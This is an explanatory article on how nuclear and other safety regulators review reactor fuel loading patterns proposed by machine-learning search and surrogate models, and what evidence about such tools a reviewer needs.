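# How a safety regulator reviews a design recommended by machine learning

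## The regulator's finding and the machine-learning recommendation

A safety regulator is a body with the legal power to permit or refuse a hazardous activity, such as running a reactor, flying a new type of aircraft or selling a medicine. A company that wants to build or change something, called the applicant, submits the design with a safety analysis. The analysis contains calculations and test results meant to show that the design stays within stated limits in normal service and in accidents. An engineer at the regulator, called the reviewer, examines the submission, asks questions about it, and drafts a finding, which is the recorded technical conclusion on whether the design meets each requirement that applies.

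Machine learning enters earlier, while the applicant is still deciding what to submit. Engineers use it to propose the arrangement of fuel in a reactor core, say, or the shape of a load-bearing bracket. A recommendation, in what follows, is a design or a choice within a design that a machine-learning system proposes and that people may accept, change or reject. By the time a reviewer sees it, software may have discarded thousands of alternatives, and the reviewer has to decide whether the survivor is safe enough. (The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, now writes "super intelligence" (SI) on its pages where it used to write AI, a change that follows Executive Order 14434 and, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), refers to the same technologies.)

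### What a finding is, and who answers for the design

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the NRC license a reactor only if it finds that the plant will give adequate protection to public health and safety. *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license*, in the government's online code (eCFR), splits that decision into several findings, including that construction is substantially complete and matches the permit, that the plant will operate according to the application and the rules, and that there is reasonable assurance that its operation will not endanger the public. Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules in the eCFR, has the same reasonable-assurance wording.

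The law requires reasonable assurance, a standard of confidence that falls short of certainty. The Act defines neither "reasonable" nor "adequate". In *Expectations for New Reactor Reviews*, a memorandum to the NRC staff who reviewed new reactors, Brown (2018) described reasonable assurance as "confidence based on a reasonable review" and said that the standard was "not the elimination of all risk". The D.C. Circuit (1975), a federal appeals court, had already quoted the regulator's statement that it did not claim absolute assurance, in a case about loss-of-coolant accidents.

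Brown's memorandum sets out a director's expectations for his staff, so it isn't law, but it describes the work in useful detail. The reviewer first identifies which regulations apply and what each of them is for. An application that shows compliance with those regulations normally gets its finding. The NRC's guidance documents describe acceptable ways of complying, but an applicant may choose another. If the application leaves a gap, the reviewer can send a formal request for additional information, or settle smaller points by telephone, in a public meeting or in an audit.

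The reviewer also looks at how close the design comes to a limit. When the margin is large, Brown saw no need to ask for details that could change the result only slightly. When it is very small, he expected a closer look at the key parameters and probably some confirmatory calculation, which the regulator runs itself to test the applicant's result. The review ends in a safety evaluation, a document that names each requirement and gives a concise basis for concluding that the design meets it.

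Brown wrote in the memorandum that being different does not justify extra requirements for a design, but that a demonstrable increase in the likelihood or consequences of failure might. He did not have machine-made designs in mind, but the same principle would seem to apply to a design with an unusual origin. If a neural network proposes a fuel arrangement that a person could equally have drawn, the arrangement is physically the same either way. People disagree about whether the reviewer should also see the network.

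The applicant stays responsible for the design, whatever tools it used. In October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse data and analyses from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the agency added a clarification that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes the agency as saying that nothing in the rule allows it to forgo an independent review. The rule concerns borrowed evidence, not software, but it's hard to see why the NRC would be more lenient about a design idea borrowed from a machine-learning model.

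Independent review requires qualified reviewers. Brown relied on the reviewer's expertise to catch an unusual design that needs more than compliance with the regulations. FedScoop reported above-normal attrition at the agency and quoted Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress in May that the people it had lost were the most senior and experienced.

The regulations are also changing. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026 that would rewrite core parts of reactor licensing. The NRC aims to put a final version before its commissioners around the end of the year. "Adequate protection" and "reasonable assurance" both appear in the Act, so a new regulation can change how an applicant demonstrates them but cannot remove them.

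Other regulators ask somewhat different questions. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) works under a general duty in British law to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The operator must meet the relevant standards and then show that any further safety improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. An aviation authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a type of aircraft after the manufacturer has shown that it complies with detailed airworthiness standards and the authority has found no feature that makes it unsafe. The authority delegates much of the detailed checking to authorised engineers who work for the manufacturer. A ship classification society, such as Lloyd's Register or DNV, is a private organisation that checks plans against its own published rules, accepts alternatives of equivalent safety, and often certifies ships on behalf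 of governments. In all these systems, the nuclear operator, the aircraft manufacturer, or the shipbuilder and owner remain responsible for the design.

An NRC reviewer applying the American standard needs to know only whether the submitted design is acceptable, not whether the applicant's files contain a better one. Under the British duty, an ONR inspector may reasonably ask why the operator rejected a safer option. If software compared thousands of options, the record of that comparison therefore becomes part of the case for the design it kept.

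### Three ways for software to recommend a design

The oldest established method is a search algorithm that calls a physics code. For reactor fuel, that code is a core simulator, which computes power and fuel burnup (the energy already extracted from the fuel) throughout the core over time. The algorithm proposes an arrangement of fuel, the simulator calculates how it would behave, and the algorithm uses the result to choose what to try next. Whether this counts as machine learning depends partly on the algorithm and partly on how the term is used. Kim, Abdo and colleagues (2024), in *Pressurized-Water Reactor Core Design using Multi-Objective Plant Fuel Reload Optimization Platform*, call their genetic algorithm artificial intelligence, although it learns nothing it could carry over to another core. Seurin and Shirvan (2024), in *Surpassing legacy approaches and human intelligence*, use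 reinforcement learning, in which a neural network adjusts its rule for proposing arrangements based on the reward each one receives. In both studies, a core simulator scores the candidates.

A core simulator takes time to run, and more detailed physics codes take far longer, so some designers replace the simulator with a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slower physics code. In *Techno-economic optimization of a heat-pipe microreactor, part I*, Seurin, Price and Nunez (2025) generated random reactor geometries, ran a detailed neutron-transport code on them, and trained surrogates on the results. They then used reinforcement learning with the surrogates to search for designs that would produce cheap electricity within limits on fuel lifetime, shutdown margin, peak heat flux and power peaking. They report that the search cut the estimated cost of electricity by more than 57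 per cent.

That study also gives a small example of how a surrogate inherits errors in the data it is trained on. The authors averaged the physics results in a way that underestimates peaking along the height of the core. They expected the error to be fairly consistent across candidates, which would preserve the ranking of designs, and that is good enough for a demonstration. But a regulator compares one design with a fixed limit, so even a consistent underestimate matters.

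Researchers have long used surrogates in arranging fuel. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) describes how Trontl and colleagues used a learned regression model to evaluate fuel arrangements quickly. *Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities* (2026) goes beyond fast scoring by using a differentiable surrogate, which lets the optimiser calculate which small change to the geometry would most improve the score and adjust the design in that direction.

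A generative model takes a written request or a set of specifications and produces a file, which may be a three-dimensional geometry, a mesh, or the input file for a physics code. It may do so without scoring any alternatives. The distinctive danger is that a plausible input file with a wrong boundary condition will run without an error and return correct physics for the wrong object. Published reactor examples of generative design are harder to find. *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions* (2025) surveys language models in the field, but its examples are identifying plant transients, classifying the events that lead to a shutdown, and assisting operators, none of which produces a design.

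A regulator considers AI that helps to run a plant separately from AI that helps to design one. Engineers can spend weeks checking a design tool's result before anyone loads the fuel, whereas a control system reads instruments and acts, or advises an operator to act, while the reactor is at power. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2023), concludes that the applicable requirements depend on the use, and treats design separately from training, maintenance and autonomous control.

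A reviewer can't tell from the type of model which case applies. *Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models* (2025) also concerns a learned core model, but for load-following, where a controller adjusts a plant's output to match demand on the grid. The vocabulary can also be misleading. In *Autonomous Control Algorithms to Simulate Boiling Water Reactor Cycle Depletion* (2021), three NRC engineers, Hudson, Tehrani and Yarsky, borrowed the phrase "autonomous control" from work on self-running microreactors, but they applied it to controlling the fuel loading, control-rod positions and coolant flow in a computer model. They wanted to build generic reactor models for the NRC's own calculations, unconnected with any licence application.

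### The running example: a fuel loading pattern

A pressurized-water reactor of a common size holds 157 fuel assemblies, each a bundle of rods on a 17-by-17 grid. At every refuelling, the operator removes the most depleted assemblies, adds fresh ones and rearranges the rest. The resulting arrangement is called the loading pattern. *Optimizing pressurized-water reactor equilibrium cycle using a novel loading pattern encoding* (2026) uses a core based on the AP1000 design that receives 57 fresh assemblies per cycle. The designer chooses where each assembly goes, how enriched the fresh uranium is, and which assemblies carry a burnable absorber, a material that absorbs neutrons early in the cycle and is gradually used up.

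The goals conflict. The operator wants a long cycle, because refuelling requires an expensive shutdown, but also wants to buy as little fresh fuel as possible. Placing fresh fuel together in the middle of the core wastes few neutrons but makes some rods much hotter than the average. Placing it at the edge evens out the power, but more neutrons leak out and age the reactor vessel. Designers track this unevenness with peaking factors, which are ratios of the highest local power to the core average. Boron dissolved in the cooling water holds down the surplus reactivity of new fuel, but designers must limit its concentration. Fresh assemblies from one cycle are also reused in the next, so optimising each cycle separately may give a poor result over several years, as Kim, Abdo and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Full-scale Demonstration of Pressurized Water Reactor Core Design Optimization*.

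A computer cannot test every possible fuel pattern. In the first of their two studies, Kim and colleagues assumed that the core repeats in eighths, which left 26 positions to fill with any of five fuel types. That allows 5²⁶ patterns, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Testing them all at one second each would take a computer some 47 billion years. With quarter symmetry instead of eighth, *Gains in operational flexibility, safety margins, and cost efficiencies* (Ivanov, Donell and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of patterns at 7.1 × 10³².

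So the software samples. In Kim and colleagues' genetic algorithm, the search begins with a population of 50 patterns, and the core simulator calculates cycle length, peaking factors and boron for each. The algorithm then favours the better patterns as parents, splices pairs of them together, and makes random swaps in the offspring. It ranks parents and offspring together, keeps the best 50 and starts again, for 50 generations. To steer the search away from unsafe patterns the authors built the limits into the score. For cycle length, where a lower score is better, it is

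score = −(cycle length) + Σ wⱼ × max(0, violation of limit j)

where the weight wⱼ sets how heavily the search punishes a breach of limit j. They gave boron a weight of 2,800 and each of two peaking factors 700, and they say frankly that they chose the weights by intuition.

That run produced 2,500 patterns, of which 1,772 were distinct and 40 satisfied every limit. Eleven of the 40 were worth choosing between, because no other pattern found was at least as good on both cycle length and fuel cost and better on one. Doubling the population to 100 gave 903 acceptable patterns, 77 of them worth choosing between. A designer who stopped at the smaller run could not have known what the larger one would produce, so the "best" pattern in this field is always the best found so far.

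Simulated annealing, an older method, repeatedly considers moving from the current pattern to a neighbouring one. It always accepts a move that improves the score, and it accepts one that worsens the score by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the algorithm gradually lowers. That probability is 37 per cent when d equals T and 5 per cent when d is three times T. The search can therefore leave a mediocre region early on, and it settles as T falls.

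The three patterns that Ivanov and colleagues present from a similar search on a generic core show how these methods affect safety margins.

| Cycle length (full-power days) | Local heat-flux peak (limit 2.1) | Rod power peak (limit 1.48) | Peak boron, ppm (limit 1,300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364.1 | 2.092 | 1.479 | 1,295.6 |
| 373.8 | 2.090 | 1.466 | 1,293.9 |
| 383.5 | 2.098 | 1.476 | 1,296.8 |

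All nine values lie within one per cent of their limits. The score rewarded longer cycles and cheaper fuel but not staying clear of a limit, so the search used up nearly all the margin. This is not a defect in the algorithm, and a designer can prevent it by giving the search stricter limits than the regulator's. Without such a precaution, an optimised design will tend to have little margin, which is when Brown wanted reviewers to look hardest and run their own calculations.

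The amount of computing varies between studies. In 2021 Hudson and colleagues, summarising earlier literature, reported about 10,000 simulations to train a neural network for choosing loading patterns and about 100,000 core-simulator runs for simulated annealing. More recently, Seurin and Shirvan aimed for 40,000 to 50,000 simulator runs and reported that their reinforcement-learning method finds good patterns within a day. These studies differ in their cores, limits and goals, so the figures don't show a trend in difficulty.

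It is also unsettled which algorithm is best. Seurin and Shirvan cite a conference comparison in which reinforcement learning beat a genetic algorithm but lost to annealing. They attribute this result to the study's setup, in which the software filled the core one position at a time. They prefer to have it fill the whole pattern at once. They estimate that their own approach saves $2.8 to $3.3 million per plant per year.

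Utilities have been slower than researchers. Seurin and Shirvan wrote in 2024 that utilities still preferred to design by hand. Duke Energy and Southern Nuclear sometimes used annealing-based software, while Constellation, another large operator, relied on manual design. But three of the people who created the patterns in the table above work for Constellation. The programme of the American Nuclear Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) session lists a paper on designing boiling-water reactor cycles with a genetic algorithm and neural-network surrogates. Its authors include Southern Nuclear staff and Hudson, Yarsky and Tehrani of the NRC, so the regulator's engineers have practical experience of this kind of search.

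In the United States, reviewers often don't assess a routine reload separately. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a licensee may make some changes without prior approval, an approach that the NRC (1997) described as successful where licensees apply it properly. Operators commonly handle ordinary reloads this way, using calculation methods that the NRC has already approved. The running example assumes a reload that does need approval, perhaps because it introduces a new type of fuel or changes a limit in the licence.

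The numbers in this example are invented. The applicant's software searches 10,000 candidate loading patterns, scoring them with a surrogate model trained on a core simulator. The applicant submits the pattern that scored best and reports a peak-power factor of 1.58, meaning that the hottest fuel rod produces 1.58 times the power of the average rod. The limit is 1.65, so the 0.07 margin has to cover any error in the calculation. The reviewer receives the submitted pattern, its reported value and a safety analysis, but not the other 9,999 candidates unless somebody asks for them.

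## Whether the regulator reviews the design, the tool or both

In August 2022, at a public meeting on the NRC's draft plan for artificial intelligence, Brian Golchert of Westinghouse, which designs reactors and makes fuel for them, asked about a case much like the running example. He said the company was looking at machine-learning optimisers to design new products and improve old ones. Companies used to send the NRC a drawing, a test and the results. If machine learning now produced the drawing and the company tested the product as before, he asked, "do I need to submit the AI?" He thought "it doesn't matter how I got to that point".

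The NRC staff's written reply is in the *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix*. The staff agreed that the plan was unclear and added words to show that they would consider AI used in design as well as in operation. They did not decide whether an applicant must submit the AI, and deferred that question until they developed a regulatory framework under the plan's first strategic goal.

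Since then the NRC has assessed its rules and started work on guidance, but it does not appear to have given Golchert a general answer. Meanwhile his company has built a tool of the kind he described. Westinghouse's *Advanced Core Engine (ACE) for Loading Pattern Optimization*, a sales document, describes a surrogate model, trained on thousands of cases run on validated physics codes, that predicts peaking, power distribution and boron in milliseconds, where the codes take minutes. Westinghouse engineers presented ACE at an NRC symposium in March 2025, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. NRC staff are also developing a core-design optimiser, BALTO, which Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* lists among the agency's research projects.

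### Arguments for and against looking behind the design

Golchert's position has considerable support in existing practice. 10 CFR 50.34, which governs the contents of applications, calls for materials, general arrangement and approximate dimensions, in enough detail to give reasonable assurance that the final design will have adequate margin. An NRC document that quotes the regulation also includes the request for special attention to "unusual or novel design features". An applicant can supply all these facts about the design without explaining how anyone thought of it.

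The NRC's quality-assurance rules, in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, also require someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design. The verifier may review the design, check it with a different calculation or test it. This check is supposed to work even when the designer was careless or mistaken, and reviewers do not validate the intuition of an engineer who draws a loading pattern by hand. The check should arguably also work when a neural network produced the design.

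The cost of review also matters. At the same meeting, Golchert worried that the NRC would "what if us to death" with requests for models, checks and uncertainty studies until the tools no longer paid for themselves. The NRC acknowledged that its requirements could lead companies to give up on AI and use something simpler. If Westinghouse is right that its optimiser finds patterns with lower peaking, discouraging its use would also mean losing a safety benefit.

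The opposing argument is that traditional verification developed around designs whose designers could answer questions. Reviewers don't check everything, so they use those answers to decide where to look harder. An engineer who has placed two fresh assemblies side by side can explain why, what she tried first and what still bothers her about it. For a machine-generated pattern, the only explanation may be that it had the best score out of 10,000. Human designers also tend to stay close to earlier cores, where the codes have a long record, but a search algorithm has no such tendency unless someone builds it in.

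An engineer can test a bracket by loading it until it breaks, but engineers calculate how a reactor core would behave in an accident rather than causing one. Even the old way of testing a loading pattern therefore means running another computer model, and the reviewer has to know whether that model is accurate for patterns like the one under review.

Neither side's argument shows that a reviewer needs the network itself. When a design has no human designer, somebody at the applicant must still be able to answer questions about it, and the engineers who set up the search can answer many of them. They know what the score rewarded, which limits they imposed and how much the candidates differed from earlier cores. Good answers to these questions give a reviewer most of what a human designer could have offered.

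Golchert's argument is sound as long as the verification is independent of the tool. If the surrogate that chose the pattern also supplied a number in the safety analysis, nobody has verified that number in the old way, and his condition isn't met. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes NRC licensing reviews as relying on accepted engineering tools and methods, and says the use of AI in design is expected to bring additional requirements. Regulators in a project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency discussed ways to keep the verification separate from the tool. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, a physics model could corroborate the AI's output, or the AI could provide a secondary analysis alongside a conventional one.

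### When a new method needs the NRC's approval

Older rules about analysis methods settle many cases without mentioning AI. The most important is 10 CFR 50.59, under which operators commonly handle ordinary reloads. It applies only if the change does not alter the technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) or meet any of eight criteria. Seven criteria concern the plant's behaviour, such as a more than minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident. Under the eighth, a licensee needs approval before it departs from a method of evaluation that its safety analysis report describes and that it used in the safety analyses or to establish the design bases.

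Under the rule, a licensee may change an element of its existing method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, but it may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended application.

Under NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, a new result is "conservative" if it lies closer to the limit than the old one, which may seem backwards. If the existing method gave the submitted pattern a peak-power factor of 1.60, against the limit of 1.65, a revised method that gives 1.62 is conservative, and the licensee may adopt it without NRC approval. A revised method that gives 1.58 gains margin without any change to the core, so the licensee needs approval unless the difference is within the margin of error for that type of analysis.

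In the running example, the rule gives Golchert a fairly clear answer. If the surrogate only picks candidates, and the applicant then runs its approved core simulator on the chosen pattern, the methods in the safety analysis report stay the same, so the eighth criterion does not apply to the surrogate. If the applicant instead uses the surrogate's value of 1.58 in the analysis, it has very probably switched to a different method, and it needs approval even if the surrogate agrees closely with the simulator.

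Many plants keep the cycle-specific limits for a reload in a core operating limits report, which they can revise for each cycle without amending the licence. But their technical specifications list the approved methods for calculating those limits, so adding a learned method requires a licence amendment.

The licensee makes the 50.59 judgement itself. It keeps a written evaluation, sends the NRC a summary at least every two years, and may have to defend the evaluation to an inspector. An optimiser that only proposes designs may therefore never come before a reviewer. If a licensee wrongly decides that its tool only proposes designs, an inspector may be the first person at the NRC to find out. At the 2022 meeting, Marty Murphy of Curtiss-Wright, a supplier to the industry, asked how the NRC would handle new staff positions on AI when a use needs no specific approval, and mentioned inspection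 procedures in particular. The NRC replied that its existing policies on imposing new positions would apply.

These criteria may not suit every new plant. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* describes an alternative, Regulatory Guide 1.261, which the NRC published in June 2026. The guide is for plants whose licences depend more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents would happen and how severe they would be. The licensing overhaul the NRC proposed in July could bring other changes.

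A company that expects to use a method many times can have it approved once. It submits a topical report describing the method and the evidence for it. The staff review the report, sometimes audit the supporting work, and issue a safety evaluation that may attach conditions. Later applicants cite the approved report and show that they meet the conditions. A single request can cover many plants. For example, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, asked the NRC to approve a way of classifying pressure-boundary components for every plant with a certain kind of risk-informed programme.

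A surrogate model is hard to cover in a topical report because the applicant may retrain it whenever the fuel changes. The retrained network has different weights and may make different errors, so the original approval may not cover it. The regulator could instead approve the training procedure and a set of acceptance tests. A topical report on monitoring electrical cables, which the NRC staff audited as part of their review, is a partial precedent. It lists techniques, none of which works for every cable, and each licensee must choose suitable ones and validate them by testing.

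### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation has a more explicit rule about when to examine the tool. Manufacturers use the standard DO-178C to show that airborne software is acceptable. Its companion, DO-330, covers tool qualification, a formal demonstration that a tool can be relied on for a stated use. A developer must qualify a tool only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output as the standard specifies.

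Engineers who use a program to write flight-control code don't have to qualify the program if they review and test its code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's. If they skip some of the review because they trust the program, they have to show that their trust is justified.

How much the developer has to show depends on what the tool could do wrong. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. A tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software could insert an error, so it must meet TQL-1 if a software failure could be catastrophic, and a lower level if a failure would be less serious. A tool that only checks the software can at worst miss an error, and it normally needs only TQL-5. This rises to TQL-4 for the more critical software if the developer uses the tool to justify dropping another check.

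DO-178C covers software, not the shape of a bracket or the arrangement of a core, but its reasoning applies to them too. The surrogate in the running example can make mistakes about the 9,999 rejected patterns without endangering anyone, since nobody will load them. An error in its estimate for the chosen pattern is also harmless if the applicant recalculates everything with approved codes. But suppose the applicant skips some accident calculations because the surrogate predicted plenty of margin. The applicant is then using the surrogate as a checking tool to justify dropping another check, and by aviation's logic should have to qualify it. That could be hard, because qualification at the higher levels relies on tracing a program's behaviour to written requirements, and nobody writes requirements for individual weights in a neural network.

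NQA-1, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for nuclear quality assurance, already includes a similar choice. An engineer who uses a computer program for design analysis must either use one that someone has verified in advance, within defined limits, or verify the results each time. A company that doesn't want to open its optimiser to inspection can verify each result instead, but it must then do the conventional analysis in full.

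### The NRC's assessment of its own rules

The NRC promised Golchert a framework, which was to start with a review of what the agency already had. The *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists this review as Task 1.1, under the strategic goal to which the staff had referred his question. The review began in June 2023, and the NRC published the resulting report, by the Southwest Research Institute, in October 2024.

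The institute began with the more than 500 regulatory guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute asked whether AI could be used within the scope of each guide, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave reviewers an adequate way to evaluate it. It then looked for conflicts in the regulations. It found potential gaps in 71 guides, fewer than 15 per cent of the total, and sorted them into eight categories.

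Most of the categories have little to do with design. The largest contains guides that imply a person will do the periodic testing and monitoring, and another contains guides that imply a person will carry out an action. Others cover breathable air and radiation in control rooms that might one day be empty, the work of radiation-safety professionals, and the training of operators. Another concerns start-up test programmes that might leave out AI systems installed in the plant.

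"Special computations" is the category closest to the running example. It covers calculations that a learned model could perform or support, and the institute considered the guidance generally insufficient for evaluating them. The regulations do not generally rule out such models, because they seldom specify how to do a calculation. The exceptions are emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, where the rules require physics-based models with particular attributes. The emergency-cooling requirement affects a loading pattern directly, since the local power peaks are inputs to that analysis. An applicant could use a surrogate to find a pattern but not to replace the emergency-cooling analysis.

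The other relevant category is "software for critical applications". The institute found the guides on developing, controlling and buying safety software adequate for what they covered. It thought machine learning might need additional guidance, for example on whether the training data are sufficient and how a system detects an input unlike anything it was trained on. It recommended writing a few new guides on these cross-cutting topics rather than adding AI to the old ones.

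An NRC page updated in November 2026 summarises the conclusion that the current framework is "generally sufficient" and that some areas could use clarification. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who leads the work, was a little more guarded in February 2025. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* quotes him as saying the regulations were "fairly flexible enough" but that matters became more nuanced when an applicant had to demonstrate qualities such as explainability.

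The "generally sufficient" finding does not settle whether a reviewer may ask about Golchert's optimiser, however. The institute asked whether AI could do work that a guide covers, but his optimiser finishes before the applicant starts any of the analysis that the guides describe.

An NRC working group took up the report's six recommendations. Four were for guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and documenting computations and predictions. The other two were to study what other federal agencies do and to run a pilot programme. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reported in September 2025 that the group had discussed nine ways to proceed. The group preferred various kinds of staff guidance, including a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It least favoured revising the old guides one by one, relying on industry standards, changing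 nothing or making a new rule. It recommended that each technical area choose its own form of guidance, starting where companies are likely to use AI soonest.

Dennis also observed that, without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether a submission is complete. He recommended that applicants meet the NRC before applying and share drafts, such as draft topical reports. This is probably the best advice available to a company in Golchert's position, since the staff can at least say what they would want to see in its case.

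*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application for a safety use of machine learning and Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to evaluate it. The team presented a draft report in March 2026. The mock application concerns condition monitoring, in which software checks equipment for signs of failure, so it will help less with reviewing a tool that is used only before anyone submits an application.

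### How much scrutiny a tool should get

A reviewer who examines the tool must also decide how closely to do so. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* offers a scale based on autonomy. Level 0 involves no AI. Level 1 covers optimisation and guidance that would not affect plant safety or control. At Level 2, algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At Level 3, the machine makes decisions and operates under human supervision, and at Level 4 it does so without supervision. The NRC expects that higher levels may need greater scrutiny, but it calls the scale notional and says other criteria will also count.

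Golchert assumed that design optimisation belonged at Level 1. But a loading pattern determines how hot the hottest rod gets, so a tool that recommends one seems to fit Level 2 better. The boundary depends on the word "could". Bradley Fox of NuclearN, which makes AI software for nuclear plants, complained about this in 2022, saying one could argue that even a plant's search algorithms affect safety. The NRC answered that it could not yet say which applications would need approval.

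Autonomy is a poor measure for design tools because it describes who acts, and in design a person always has to sign the drawing and order the fuel. The tool will therefore never rise above Level 2, whether the engineers spend a month on their own analysis or accept its top-ranked pattern after a glance.

The NRC explored a finer scheme, the risk-informed graded approach, in a report of February 2026. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, lists its four factors:

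- the risk significance of the monitored component, on the four-step scale in 10 CFR 50.69;
- the function of the monitoring, which may describe a condition, diagnose a fault or predict one;
- the significance of a failure, such as an incorrect action or a malfunction;
- the maturity of the technology, from proven to novel.

The NRC wrote the scheme for condition monitoring, and the first two factors make sense only if there is a component to monitor. The last two would apply to a design tool without much change.

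A scheme from medicines regulation fits the running example better. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI that companies use to produce information supporting a decision about a drug. Under the draft, the company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the model's risk by combining model influence, which is how much the model's output contributes to the answer relative to other evidence, with decision consequence, which is how serious the outcome would be if the answer were wrong. The greater the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model is credible for that role.

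In one of the FDA's examples, a model's output alone determines which trial participants can safely go home instead of staying in hospital for monitoring after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision are both high. A company that cannot show that a model is credible enough for such a use can, among other options, add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model.

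The FDA's 2025 draft guidance excludes AI used in drug discovery. A company may use a model to choose a molecule without assessing the model under this framework, because the molecule still has to go through laboratory and clinical studies. This is very close to the answer Golchert wanted. According to Lamb, the NRC staff have mentioned the FDA as a possible source of ideas. FDA guidance does not bind companies even when it is final, and anyone relying on the wording should check whether the agency has replaced the draft.

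The FDA's scheme can be applied to the loading pattern by asking whether the submitted pattern keeps the peak-power factor below 1.65. A wrong answer could lead to damaged fuel in an accident, so the consequence is high. The model's influence depends on which program calculated the pattern's factor of 1.58.

| | An approved core simulator calculated 1.58 | The surrogate calculated 1.58 |
|---|---|---|
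| NRC autonomy level | 2 | 2 |
| FDA model influence | Low | High |
| FDA decision consequence | High | High |
| Resulting FDA model risk | Moderate | High |

The FDA has no formula for combining the two factors, so the "moderate" in the first column could arguably be "low". The difference between the columns is harder to dispute, and the autonomy scale does not capture it. That difference also determines whether the licensee needs approval under 50.59 and whether an aviation developer has to qualify a tool.

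The grade also depends on what the regulator asks. A British inspector asking about safer options would want to know how the submitted pattern compared with the other 9,999. If the surrogate's scores are the only evidence for that comparison, as they may be, the surrogate has a high influence on the answer, even if an approved simulator calculated the 1.58.

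## What evidence about the model a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence about a learned model whenever the finding depends on the model's numbers, such as the surrogate's 1.58 or its scores for the rejected patterns.

The applicant can put this evidence in a file that covers the model's purpose, training data and test results, and the version that produced the recommendation. Any of these items can be accurate but still mislead the reviewer.

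### Purpose and training data

The file should first state the model's purpose and the limits of its use. For the surrogate, the stated purpose might be to rank loading patterns for a 157-assembly core with two named fuel types at full power. If the surrogate's value of 1.58 then appears in the safety analysis, the reviewer knows that the applicant has used the model beyond its stated purpose.

In a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) place AI that helps design safety systems among the uses where people have time to verify the output before acting on it. They add that an undetected error could still significantly affect safety, so the outputs need a robust verification process. The paper sets out principles and imposes no requirements.

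People can still run the model outside a written limit, so the limit is more useful if the software checks each input and rejects any that fall outside it.

The applicant also needs to say which version of the core simulator produced the training data, because a surrogate inherits the simulator's errors. The applicant should also say whether the training patterns lie within the simulator's validated range, which is the set of conditions under which its results have matched measurements closely enough.

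The reviewer needs to know how many training patterns resemble the submitted one, because the total number of training cases is a poor guide to coverage. In Kim and colleagues' first run, only about 2 per cent of the distinct patterns met every limit, even though the algorithm was already favouring good ones. A surrogate trained on a similar mixture would learn mostly from patterns that break at least one limit and so would never be loaded.

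Coverage also depends on which quantities the developers measure. *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that NRC engineers built to monitor the recirculation pumps of a simulated boiling-water reactor. One network detected that something was wrong, and the other identified which of six malfunctions had occurred. Both did well on those six, but performance fell when the engineers simulated a leaking heat-exchanger tube, which neither had been trained on. The engineers concluded that the seven measurements they had chosen, out of 46 recorded, could not characterise the leak. More data on the same seven measurements would probably not have solved the problem.

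The equivalent mistake in the running example would be to leave the burnup of the reused assemblies out of the surrogate's inputs. Two cores with different power peaks could then have identical inputs.

### What a good test score shows

Developers normally set aside part of their data before training and test the finished model on it. A good score on this held-out data is evidence that the model has learned general patterns and not just memorised its examples. The evidence weakens if the developers adjust the model in response to the score and test it again on the same data, because they are fitting the model to the test data. Careful developers use a separate portion of the data for these adjustments and keep the test data for the final test.

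Even a properly separated test gives only limited evidence of how a model will perform in use. Tyler Cody of the Virginia Tech National Security Institute explained why at the August 2022 meeting where Golchert asked his question. Developers usually split their data at random, so the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Cody's written comment, in the NRC's *Fiscal Years 2023-2027 Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix*, is that "identically distributed testing checks that the algorithm is working". Such testing does not check that the function the algorithm produced will work in the variety of situations where it will be used.

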